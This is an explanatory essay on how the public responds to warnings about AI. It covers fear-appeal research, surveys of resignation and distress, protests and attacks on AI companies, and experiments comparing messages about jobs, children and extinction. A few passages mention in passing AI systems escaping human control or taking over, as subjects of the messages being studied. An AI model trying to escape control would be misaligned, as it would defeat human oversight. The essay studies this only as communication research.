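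This suggests that a correction of the outage story should include the actual cause, which was that workers replacing copper wire flooded an old network. People who are told only that "it was not AI" still have no explanation for the grounded planes. In November such explanations came slowly. *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers* (Cooper, 2026) describes even loyal supporters of the president accusing the administration of lying or hiding information. Political Wire's *Bots Amplified Conspiracy Theories About Tech Outages* (2026) quotes a report by the news site Axios that automated accounts spread suspicions of coordinated attacks and cover-ups where substantive explanations were missing.

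### Warning people beforehand

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim, or about a common trick, before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues tested this in 2022 with short videos about tricks such as emotional language and false choices between two options. In laboratory-style studies with more than 6,000 people, viewers became better at recognising the tricks. When the videos ran as YouTube advertisements, recognition rose by about 5 percentage points within a day. None of the videos was about AI, and recognising a trick in a quiz is easier than resisting it in a feed full of alarming posts.

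A warning can also make people suspicious of everything. A checker can test for this by measuring discernment:

discernment = share of true stories believed − share of false stories believed

Suppose a class believes 80 percent of true stories about AI and 50 percent of false ones. After a lesson on scare stories, the figures are 65 and 35 percent. The pupils now believe fewer false stories, but their discernment, the gap between the two figures, is still 30 points. They have become more doubtful without getting better at telling true from false. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham found roughly this pattern when they reanalysed studies of prebunking games in 2023.

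John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes in two experiments published in 2022. The warnings made people more likely to think that real videos were fake, and did not help them spot fake ones. A lesson on AI rumours should therefore include some alarming stories that are true, such as the one about Claude submitting a form on a real website.

### What changes when a false belief goes

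People often give up a false belief but keep the attitude behind it. In seven experiments over 11 years, Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin told Americans how many immigrants there really were. Participants, who had guessed far too high, lowered their estimates, but their views on immigration hardly changed. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found much the same when they corrected statements by Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him as much as before.

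False claims can still affect what people intend to do. In 2020 Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed British and American adults either misinformation or accurate information about Covid vaccines. The share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about 6 percentage points more among people who saw misinformation than among those who saw accurate information.

The difference may be how directly a belief guides an action. Someone who learns that the killer drone was a thought experiment will probably go on opposing autonomous weapons for other reasons. Schwartz had only one reason to trust the cases in his filing, and if he had read a sentence saying that chatbots invent sources, he might have checked the cases in a law library.

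## Recognising what people do when they feel powerless

A person can believe a true and frightening fact about AI and do nothing useful about it. After reading the same article about voice fraud, one man agrees on a password with his family, while another turns the page whenever he sees the word "AI". The article alone does not explain the difference. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain such differences, and researchers have since used it mostly for health campaigns.

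### Judging the threat, then the response

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes two judgements people make when they meet a warning. They first judge the threat by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they go no further. US health officials met this problem in 1988, when they announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but most people assumed their own homes were fine, and few responded.

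If the threat seems serious, people then judge both response efficacy (whether the recommended action would work) and self-efficacy (whether they could carry it out). Worthington's *Fear Appeals* gives the example of a student in Alaska who reads a warning about icy pavements. She may believe ice cleats would prevent a fall but be unable to afford them.

People's response depends on how the two judgements compare. When they feel that their efficacy outweighs the threat, they act on the danger, which Witte calls danger control. When they feel that the threat outweighs their efficacy, they try to manage their own fear instead, which Witte calls fear control. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or get angry with whoever is warning them. Either response is stronger when the perceived threat is greater.

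Witte's "critical point" is where the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. Someone with moderate efficacy becomes more willing to act as a warning gets more frightening, until she reaches this point. Then she stops trying to reduce the danger and starts coping with her fear instead. People who see no remedy reach the critical point at once, and those who are sure of the remedy never do.

To apply this in a survey, a researcher has to put threat and efficacy on the same scale. One way is to calculate

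balance = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

where z is how many standard deviations a person's score lies above or below the average of everyone surveyed. A positive balance suggests danger control and a negative one fear control. But the average balance is always zero, so in most samples roughly half the people will come out negative, even if nearly everyone is coping well. The measure can show that Ruth is closer to fear control than her brother. It can't show what share of the public is in fear control.

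### Voice fraud down both paths

Suppose Ruth's father reads a warning about voice fraud in his local paper. He has savings, and Ruth posts videos, so the threat seems severe and likely. The article advises families to agree on a password. He phones Ruth that evening, and they choose the name of an old family dog. He is still uneasy, but a fraudster would now find it harder to rob him.

If the article instead ended with an expert saying that nobody can tell a cloned voice from a real one, Ruth's father would face the same threat with nothing to do about it. He might skip the next article on AI, tell Ruth that only fools fall for that sort of thing, or complain that newspapers like to frighten old people. Any of these would make him feel better without protecting his savings.

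Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether someone is controlling a danger or avoiding thinking about it. A man who stops answering calls from unknown numbers may be taking a sensible precaution, or he may just want to put fraud out of his mind. It would help to ask what he would do if a call seemed to come from Ruth's own number. If he is controlling the danger, he will probably have an answer.

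Extinction risk fits the model less well. Ruth can write to her senator or join a campaign, but she may reasonably doubt that one letter will change anything. Read strictly, the model implies that a convincing warning about extinction will push most people into fear control. People can avoid this through what the psychologist Albert Bandura called collective efficacy, the belief that a group they belong to can get something done. The model barely covers this, because Witte's examples are mostly things one person can do alone, such as wearing sunscreen.

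No household could remove the danger of a nuclear accident. After Chernobyl, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. These reassurances addressed the risk of an accident, which was the topic that interested people least in a French poll near two nuclear power stations. Only 11 percent wanted information about that risk, while 40 percent wanted to know what would protect the public if an accident happened. Another 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radioactivity.

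### Whether warnings without advice backfire

The evidence doesn't support the lesson many campaigners have taken from this model, that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them do the opposite of what the message recommends. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

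Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, so the typical person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. Because the smaller effect was still clearly above zero, Tannenbaum and colleagues rejected the strong claim that messages without an efficacy statement backfire and kept the weaker claim that they persuade less.

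They also found that warnings worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a habit. Agreeing on a family password is closer to a one-time action. Making a message more frightening didn't help beyond a certain level. In 21 samples, the average difference in persuasion between strong and moderate fear was close to zero, though individual results ranged from a large drop to a large rise.

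These averages are consistent with some of what Witte described. The studies measured whether people moved toward the recommendation, not whether they slept badly or avoided the subject afterwards, and only 71 of the 248 samples measured fear at all. In studies that measured defensive reactions, these were strongest when a frightening message gave people little reason to think they could reduce the threat. A group can therefore be slightly more persuaded on average while some of its members stop listening. Also, 202 of the samples concerned health, where a doctor can usually recommend something that works.

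Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used stricter criteria. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they intended. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. This is a fairer test of Witte's model, but only six studies met the criteria, so one or two unusual results could have changed the finding. Even on this reading, a warning without a remedy is ineffective rather than harmful.

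*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and found that fear appeals had more influence on intentions and behaviour when they explained that the recommended action works. Telling people that they were able to do it made no difference. Perhaps most of the actions were too easy to need encouragement, or a sentence in a leaflet can't give people confidence they don't have. For voice fraud, this suggests that telling people "a password stops the caller because he can't guess it" would help more than telling them "you can do it".

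### Helplessness as the starting point

The best-known theory of why people and animals give up comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave some dogs electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Other dogs received the same shocks but could not stop them. When the researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a low barrier, most of those that had never had control stayed put. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that their actions were useless, and called this learned helplessness.

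In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman wrote that they had got their theory backwards. Decades of work on rats had shown that passivity is the brain's default, unlearned response to a long unpleasant experience, and that animals instead learn that they have control. When a rat can stop a shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and suppresses the passive response. That experience also makes the rat keep trying later, even after shocks it can't stop.

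If something similar holds for people, someone who seems indifferent to AI may never have had the experience of influencing it, rather than having tried and failed. A small success, such as switching off an AI feature or getting a school to change its rules, might then help her more than being told she has power. This would fit the finding that self-efficacy statements add little to a fear appeal. But a rat receiving shocks is in a very different position from a person reading about AI, so it is better to test this hypothesis than to base a campaign on it.

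### Resignation

People can also go along with a technology they dislike because objecting seems pointless. In 2019 the communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow used the term "digital resignation" to describe the state of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argued that companies encourage this resignation, for instance by writing privacy policies in jargon and making settings hard to find.

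Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy measured resignation in a 2015 survey of about 1,500 Americans. They found that 84 percent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and 65 percent had come to accept that they had little. They classed the 58 percent who agreed with both statements as resigned. The survey suggested that many people who hand over their data have given up, rather than made a trade they consider fair, as marketers had claimed. People who knew more about how marketers use data were also more willing to give it away for a discount, so ignorance can't explain the resignation.

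In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 57 percent of US adults thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, 30 percent thought they had some, and 13 percent a lot. Sixty-one percent wanted more control, up from 55 percent a year earlier, while 17 percent were comfortable with the control they had and 21 percent weren't sure.

It is tempting to call the 57 percent resigned, but some of them may not care. Resignation needs both answers, and the overlap between two groups must lie within these limits:

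A + B − 100 ≤ both ≤ the smaller of A and B

Of Americans, 57 percent feel they have little control and 61 percent want more, so anywhere from 18 to 57 percent could be in both groups. People in both groups may not have given up, since someone who has just joined a campaign against a data centre would probably give the same two answers.

The pattern is similar for medical care. In a June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used*, 53 percent said they had little or no say over whether a doctor or other provider uses AI in their healthcare, and 63 percent wanted more say.

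Some of this powerlessness is about detecting AI-generated content. In the 2025 survey, 76 percent of Americans thought it very or extremely important to be able to tell whether a picture, video or text came from AI or a person, but 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could. In Witte's terms, they care about the threat but lack self-efficacy. Their doubt may be justified, and a lesson that made them more confident without making them better at spotting fakes would leave them easier to fool.

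Confidence in political remedies is also low. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans, which suggests that the answers depend partly on who holds the White House. According to Fortune, an AP-NORC poll in October found little confidence in either party to manage AI. People who give these answers may have self-efficacy without response efficacy, because they believe they can vote but doubt that voting would help.

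### Telling one person's response from another's

People can behave the same way for different reasons. Someone who never mentions AI may be avoiding a frightening subject or have no interest in it, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may be keen or resigned. Asking people about their reasons usually helps more than watching what they do.

| Response | What it can look like | A question that helps to identify it |
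| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoidance | Switches off the news when AI comes up | How does she feel when someone else raises it? |
| Indifference | Never brings AI up | The same question |
| Resignation | Clicks "accept" and says companies will do what they like | Would he still want things to be different? |
| Distress | Lies awake, can't concentrate at work | How long has this gone on, and what has it stopped her doing? |
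| Refusal | Won't use a chatbot | Could he use one if he wanted to? |
| Learning | Takes a course in using AI | Which danger does she hope it will reduce? |

People who refuse to use AI can easily be mistaken for people who don't know how. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 percent of US adults said they never use one. These non-users rated five possible reasons as major, minor or not a reason. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60 percent, worry about personal information for 54 percent, and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy for 45 percent. Not knowing how to use them was a major reason for 29 percent of non-users, or about 15 percent of all adults. Hardly anyone said they feared being judged.

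Free lessons would therefore not address the main objection of most people who don't use chatbots. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year, including 40 percent who said "not at all" likely. Some are refusing on principle, and others have no use for a chatbot, perhaps because they are retired and have no emails to write. Some people who said "not interested" could also be avoiding chatbots out of fear, because that answer is easier to give a pollster than "it scares me".

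Being wary of AI doesn't reliably lead people to refuse it. In the same February survey, 48 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over. Yet 66 percent of the younger group used chatbots, compared with 23 percent of people aged 65 and over. A student whose classmates all use AI may think refusing would lower her marks without changing anything, which is close to what Draper and Turow described. Or she may find AI useful and still think it is bad for society.

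Learning to use AI can be danger control, but only for some dangers. An accountant who takes a course and learns to check a chatbot's sums is less likely to send a client a wrong figure, and she may keep her job longer. The course does nothing about surveillance or extinction. If she took it because news about rogue AI frightened her, she has found something to do, but it doesn't reduce the danger she fears.

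### What users say about agency and purpose

The May 2026 survey of 1,505 US adults by Elon University in North Carolina asked about agency, meaning people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Rainie and Anderson report that 55 percent were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically, while 15 percent were confident. On motivation and purpose, 46 percent were not confident and 15 percent were.

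The survey also asked people to choose between two statements about AI. 64 percent chose the statement that AI would undermine our sense of purpose by replacing us in most tasks, while 36 percent chose the statement that it would let us find greater purpose by freeing us from routine. There was no middle option, so the 64 percent probably includes many people with mixed feelings.

People who use AI were much more positive about its effect on themselves than the public was about its effect on humanity. Among users of chatbots and similar tools, 42 percent said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8 percent said it had made it worse. When they thought about AI, 23 percent always or very often felt empowered, 13 percent felt anxious and 5 percent felt useless. These figures exclude people who avoid AI, some of whom may do so because it makes them anxious. The adults surveyed may also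 have been unusually keen on AI. Sixty-five percent of them had used such a tool in the past week, whereas Pew had found three months earlier that 49 percent of adults ever used a chatbot.

People can guard against one risk of AI while giving in to another. Users reported some loss of control over their habits. At least some of the time, 51 percent felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts, and 39 percent said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers. Many also took steps to avoid false answers. Two-thirds checked answers against other sources, and 51 percent had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly.

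When asked who could help people adapt, 39 percent of adults thought technology companies would be very or extremely effective, and 34 percent thought this of colleges and universities. They had much less confidence in the courts and in state and federal government. This is a problem for anyone hoping to restore a sense of control through democratic politics, because people expect little from the institutions they can vote for compared with most others.

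### Distress and what therapists see

Worry about AI is not in itself a mental disorder. Clinicians diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively about several things on most days for at least six months, finds it hard to stop, and suffers or functions badly as a result. A translator who has lost half her clients to AI and worries about rent has a realistic concern, even if she also sleeps badly. Therapy might help her sleep without solving her shortage of work.

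In 2025 Stephanie McNamara and the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton, of the University of Florida, proposed the term "AI replacement dysfunction" for distress about losing one's work to AI. The proposed signs include insomnia, denial and a loss of professional identity. They offered it as an idea for clinicians to consider, not an established disorder, and did not measure how many people have it.

A 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association found that 38 percent of US workers worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete. Of these, 64 percent said they felt tense or stressed during a typical working day, compared with 38 percent of those who weren't worried. AI may have caused some of that stress, but people under strain tend to worry about many things, and insecure jobs are stressful with or without AI.

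Therapy companies also publish figures on AI anxiety, which call for caution because the companies sell the treatment. A company could truthfully report that the share of clients who mentioned AI had doubled in a year, but a rise from 1 to 2 percent would hardly show widespread distress. Clients have also chosen to seek help, and they talk about what is in the news. A therapist who hears about AI every week learns something about her clients, but she can't tell from this how common such worry is among people who never come to therapy.

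A good therapist might not try to turn all fear control into danger control. In 1984, the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman distinguished between coping that changes the problem and coping that changes how one feels about it, and they regarded the second as sensible when the problem can't be changed. Ruth's brother, awake at night over extinction, can perhaps do an hour of useful work on it. After that, reading less about AI before bed is a reasonable choice. It becomes a problem if he also ignores a warning he could act on, such as one about voice fraud.

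### Protests, strikes and data centres

Witte counted angry protest as a form of fear control. Her example was people living next to a nuclear reactor, who might deny the danger, ignore it or protest. This classification looks wrong for many AI protests, because protesters often ask for something specific and sometimes get it.

Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in May 2023, partly over AI, and stayed out for 148 days. The contract they won bars studios from treating AI as a writer and from requiring writers to use it. They belonged to a union and the studios needed their work, so they had good reason to think a strike could succeed.

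Protests about extinction have been much smaller. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked the head of DeepMind to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if the other leading companies did too. DeepMind didn't agree, but Trazzi had worked out a demand that it might accept if its rivals cooperated, which suggests he hadn't given up.

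Local opposition to data centres has had more success. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion in US projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects made up most of that total, and delays can have other causes too. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre after residents filled public meetings to object to its use of water and power. The developer then pursued a version of the project outside the city, so the vote may not have stopped the data centre from being built.

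Not all opposition to data centres comes from fear of AI. Someone who objects to one near his home may be worried about noise or his electricity bill, and would object to a warehouse as well. For opponents who also fear AI, objecting to a data centre can affect a decision, because a council has to approve the building and its members live nearby.

### School bans and the elections of November 2026

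In September 2026, the two largest US school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, September 2026) describes New York's ban as covering elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles' as a moratorium for all students. Officials made these decisions, so the bans are weak evidence of what parents feel. They also shift control from one group to another, since a parent who was anxious about chatbots may feel that somebody has finally acted, while her son has lost the choice to practise his French with one.

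Voters had a chance to act in the midterm elections. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, November 2026), by a US law firm, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups in favour of AI safety did well.

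This fits what the polls showed about efficacy. A voter who trusts neither party to manage AI has little reason to choose a senator on that basis, but a ballot measure lets her vote directly on a local data centre, and the majority's decision takes effect. Local costs may explain the pattern just as well, though. Someone who has never thought about who controls AI still has a reason to vote if her electricity bill goes up.

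Election results do not show how many people voted out of fear of AI. Candidates may talk about AI because their advisers expect it to help, and a campaign group may back a winner who would have won anyway. To learn whether voters felt their vote on AI mattered, pollsters would have to ask them.

### Whether people who act feel powerless

Research on other causes suggests that people who join collective action mostly believe it can work. In 2008, Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined earlier studies and found that taking part, or intending to, had a correlation of about 0.34 with believing the group could succeed. The correlations with a sense of injustice and with identifying with the group were about as strong. Fear was not among the three factors they tested.

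These correlations don't show whether the sense of efficacy or the action came first. Someone may join a campaign because they think it can win, or start to think so after taking part. If Maier and Seligman are right that people learn control from experience, the second explanation may matter a good deal, and a campaign could create some of the efficacy it needs.

People who feel powerless alone can also feel effective in a group. Ruth's neighbour might tell Pew that he has no control over AI in his life, since he didn't ask for it in his search results or at his doctor's. That same evening, he might go to a planning meeting expecting to win. A communicator who looked only at his survey answer would wrongly conclude that he had given up.

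Acting may help people cope even when it changes little. In a 2022 study of 284 young adults in the United States, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that those who were more anxious about climate change also had more symptoms of depression, but only if they took little part in collective action. Joining others may protect anxious people from despair, but it is equally possible that people who are already depressed lack the energy to join. So no one can promise a frightened teenager that going to a protest about AI will make her feel better, though it would be reasonable for her to try.

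### Threats and violence

A very small number of people have threatened or attacked AI companies. In November 2025, WIRED reported, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a suspected threat from a man formerly involved with the protest group Stop AI. The group said he was no longer a member and that it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then threatening to burn down the company's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity.

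Such attacks are extremely rare compared with the fear itself. If 38 percent of American adults are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, as Quinnipiac's September poll suggests, that is about 100 million people. Even a hundred attacks, each by a different person, would involve only one in a million of them. Being very concerned about extinction is therefore almost useless for predicting whether someone is dangerous, and a journalist who uses an attack to illustrate public fear of AI is describing a different group of people.

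There is some evidence that despair about ordinary politics matters more here than fear does. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues published surveys of German students protesting against tuition fees and of Muslims in India and Britain. People who thought peaceful action could work were more willing to take part in it. They were no more likely to support violence or other extreme action, and in some cases support was higher among people who didn't think peaceful action could work, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to lose. But the surveys mostly measured what people supported or said they might do, and very few people who approve of an attack in a questionnaire ever carry one out.

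## Choosing which risks to talk about and in what tone

A message about AI can cover only a few risks before people lose interest, so the writer has to choose. A school planning an evening for parents could talk about jobs, chatbots that befriend children, or human extinction, and it could try to alarm the parents or encourage them. Researchers have tested both choices, mostly by showing people a short text online and asking for their views a few minutes later.

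### Jobs, children and extinction compared

The most direct comparison of topics is Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues' *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). In October 2025, they asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

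The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. In each round, a person saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone did 15 rounds, so each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average. The method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale many people call every message good.

The simplest way to score a message is

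score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

Suppose a message about jobs appears 3,500 times, and people choose it as best 1,225 times and as worst 525 times. Its score is (1,225 − 525)/3,500, or 0.20. If a message about extinction appears as often, and people choose it as best 700 times and as worst 1,225 times, its score is −0.15.

In the real test, jobs came first and children second. All three messages about children did about equally well, so this theme depended least on wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. Existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

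### What the ranking leaves open

These scores are relative. Every round produces one best and one worst message, so the average score across all 18 is always about zero. A negative score means that a message did worse than the others in the test, not that it put people off. Two messages could also have very different scores but nearly the same effect, for example if the jobs message would get 12 percent of readers to sign a petition and the extinction message 11 percent.

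The score also hides people with strong minority views. In the invented example, the extinction message was the best of four one time in five. A campaign that needs a million signatures should probably avoid that message, but one that needs a few hundred committed volunteers might do well with it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of extinction moved the people who already work on AI safety, though they consider those people unusual.

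With only three messages per theme, one weak message can lower a whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, where people disliked a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had left them doubting what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Extinction might also have scored higher with three better messages, but it did badly in so many groups that it probably still wouldn't have scored above jobs.

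Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why extinction did badly: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes, and nothing in their lives resembles an AI takeover. The researchers say they have no direct evidence of this for AI. The claim about death also relies on terror management theory, and in 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that a group of laboratories had failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic findings.

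A simpler explanation is that people were answering a question about action. Someone who fears extinction may think a petition could get chatbots out of her son's school but could not stop a race between the world's largest companies. She would choose the message about children, even if extinction frightened her more. This would fit a Quinnipiac poll a year later, in which 73 percent of Americans were concerned about human survival.

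People may also respond to a message differently from how they say they would. In the same project's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme won the test, but it may therefore lead more people to sign up for a course than to write to a senator.

The test didn't measure accuracy either, so a message claiming that AI will take every office job by 2028 might have scored very well. Trippenbach and colleagues are open about wanting the public to demand regulation, and their method suits that purpose. A teacher has a different problem, because the subjects people find most compelling are often the ones they already know about. Most Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but many overlook the ways a developer can do harm while collecting training data. An evening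 talk about jobs might therefore attract many parents but teach them little.

### From children's safety to extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to keep the risk of extinction in mind. They hope public anger about present harms will lead to rules that also reduce that risk. For example, a law passed after a chatbot harmed a teenager could require companies to test their systems before release, let independent auditors inspect them, and protect employees who report problems. Those rules would also help if a later system tried to escape human control.

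They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. But they warn that concern about AI could stop at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. The school bans of September 2026 show how this could happen. The bans answer a worry about children by limiting what pupils may use, but they don't require any company to test anything.

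A campaigner who takes this route should also decide how open to be about her reasons. If extinction is her main reason for wanting audits, parents who came to hear about chatbots may feel misled when they find out. She could avoid this by telling them both reasons.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

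Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group's headlines were all about catastrophic risks, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

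As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| What people rated about present harms | Month and scale | Difference |
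| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capacity to cause them | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| How likely they are | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| How likely they are | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
| How large their impact would be | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

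Six of the seven differences are increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance, and they adjusted their results for the number of tests because about three of 69 would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the adjustment, only the increase of 0.18 in February was clearly significant.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which was just short of statistical significance. But the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. June showed an increase of 0.11 points, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. A teacher who mentions extinction probably doesn't have to worry that her pupils will stop caring about bias or fraud.

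People in the June experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would have a similar impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential harm here means the end of humanity. Perhaps many people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad.

The critics are partly worried about how institutions set priorities, which these experiments can't test. Survey respondents can rate every harm as serious, but a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with one grant has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this distinction between individuals and institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Researchers could test this by counting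 the hearings and grants devoted to each kind of risk before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023.

### Early experiments on extinction messages

The first experiments on AI messages used very short texts. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, published in 2021, tested single-sentence arguments. Among Americans who read no argument, 58 percent supported developing AI. Support was 59 percent among those who read that AI could improve lives and 55 percent among those who read that it could mean the end of humanity. The researchers also showed some people pictures, including menacing robots from films, but the pictures did not change opinion.

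In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested real news articles and videos. *Paper Summary* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Before and after reading or watching them, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

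This design has no control group, so it can't show how much of the rise came from what people read or watched. Someone who is asked the same question again right after watching a video called "LAST WARNING" can guess what answer the researcher hopes for. Georgiadis also counted anyone who gave a higher figure the second time as more aware, but people who guess a percentage twice will often give different numbers, and some of the second guesses will be higher. *AI X-risk in the News*, a follow-up by the same group, also questioned people before and after. So did the organisers of a Harvard event, where the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

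One reader of the Dutch group's summary objected to its measure of success and didn't want to judge a project by how many more people had a new nightmare. Someone from the project replied that people can handle such emotions and have a right to know. The disagreement is about aims, so a better experiment wouldn't settle it. A higher estimate may be a success for someone who wants the public to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that people are better informed, because nobody knows the correct figure.

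### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna Roniger compared tones in an experiment with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She wrote three articles, each explaining that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the articles.

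The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. In the control group, 2 percent rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 9 percent of those who had read the fearful article. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low. But they found the article less credible, which weakened its effect.

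All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was at least about a quarter of a standard deviation. The hopeful article therefore did at least roughly as well as the fearful one.

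Readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by convincing people that regulation could work and by being more believable. Its effect therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that feeling hopeful makes people want regulation. This fits Tannenbaum's finding that fear appeals persuade more when they include a statement about efficacy.

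The best tone also depends on the policy. When Roniger asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, the fearful article had the strongest effect. Support for a pause rose with fear and fell with hope. This makes sense, because reading that efforts to make AI safe are going well gives people a reason to fund those efforts but less reason to pause development. A group campaigning for safety tests could use the hopeful article, but it might weaken the case for a pause.

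The fearful and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read more about AI risk or bring it up in conversation. A message that arouses no feeling may therefore be the worst choice for encouraging people to do either.

Roniger acknowledges that she tested many things without firm predictions and that the articles differed in more than emotion. With only one article per tone, nobody can tell whether readers responded to the hope or to the particular facts that made the article hopeful. A stronger experiment would use several articles for each tone and mention the same remedies in all of them.

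### Whole articles about benefits or risks

Most people read about AI's ordinary uses more often than about extinction. In May 2024 Palm and colleagues tested this kind of coverage on 3,165 Americans, using mock news articles of about 400 words. Some people read about how AI would improve jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read about how it could damage them, for example by leaving students unable to write. A control group read only a brief definition of AI.

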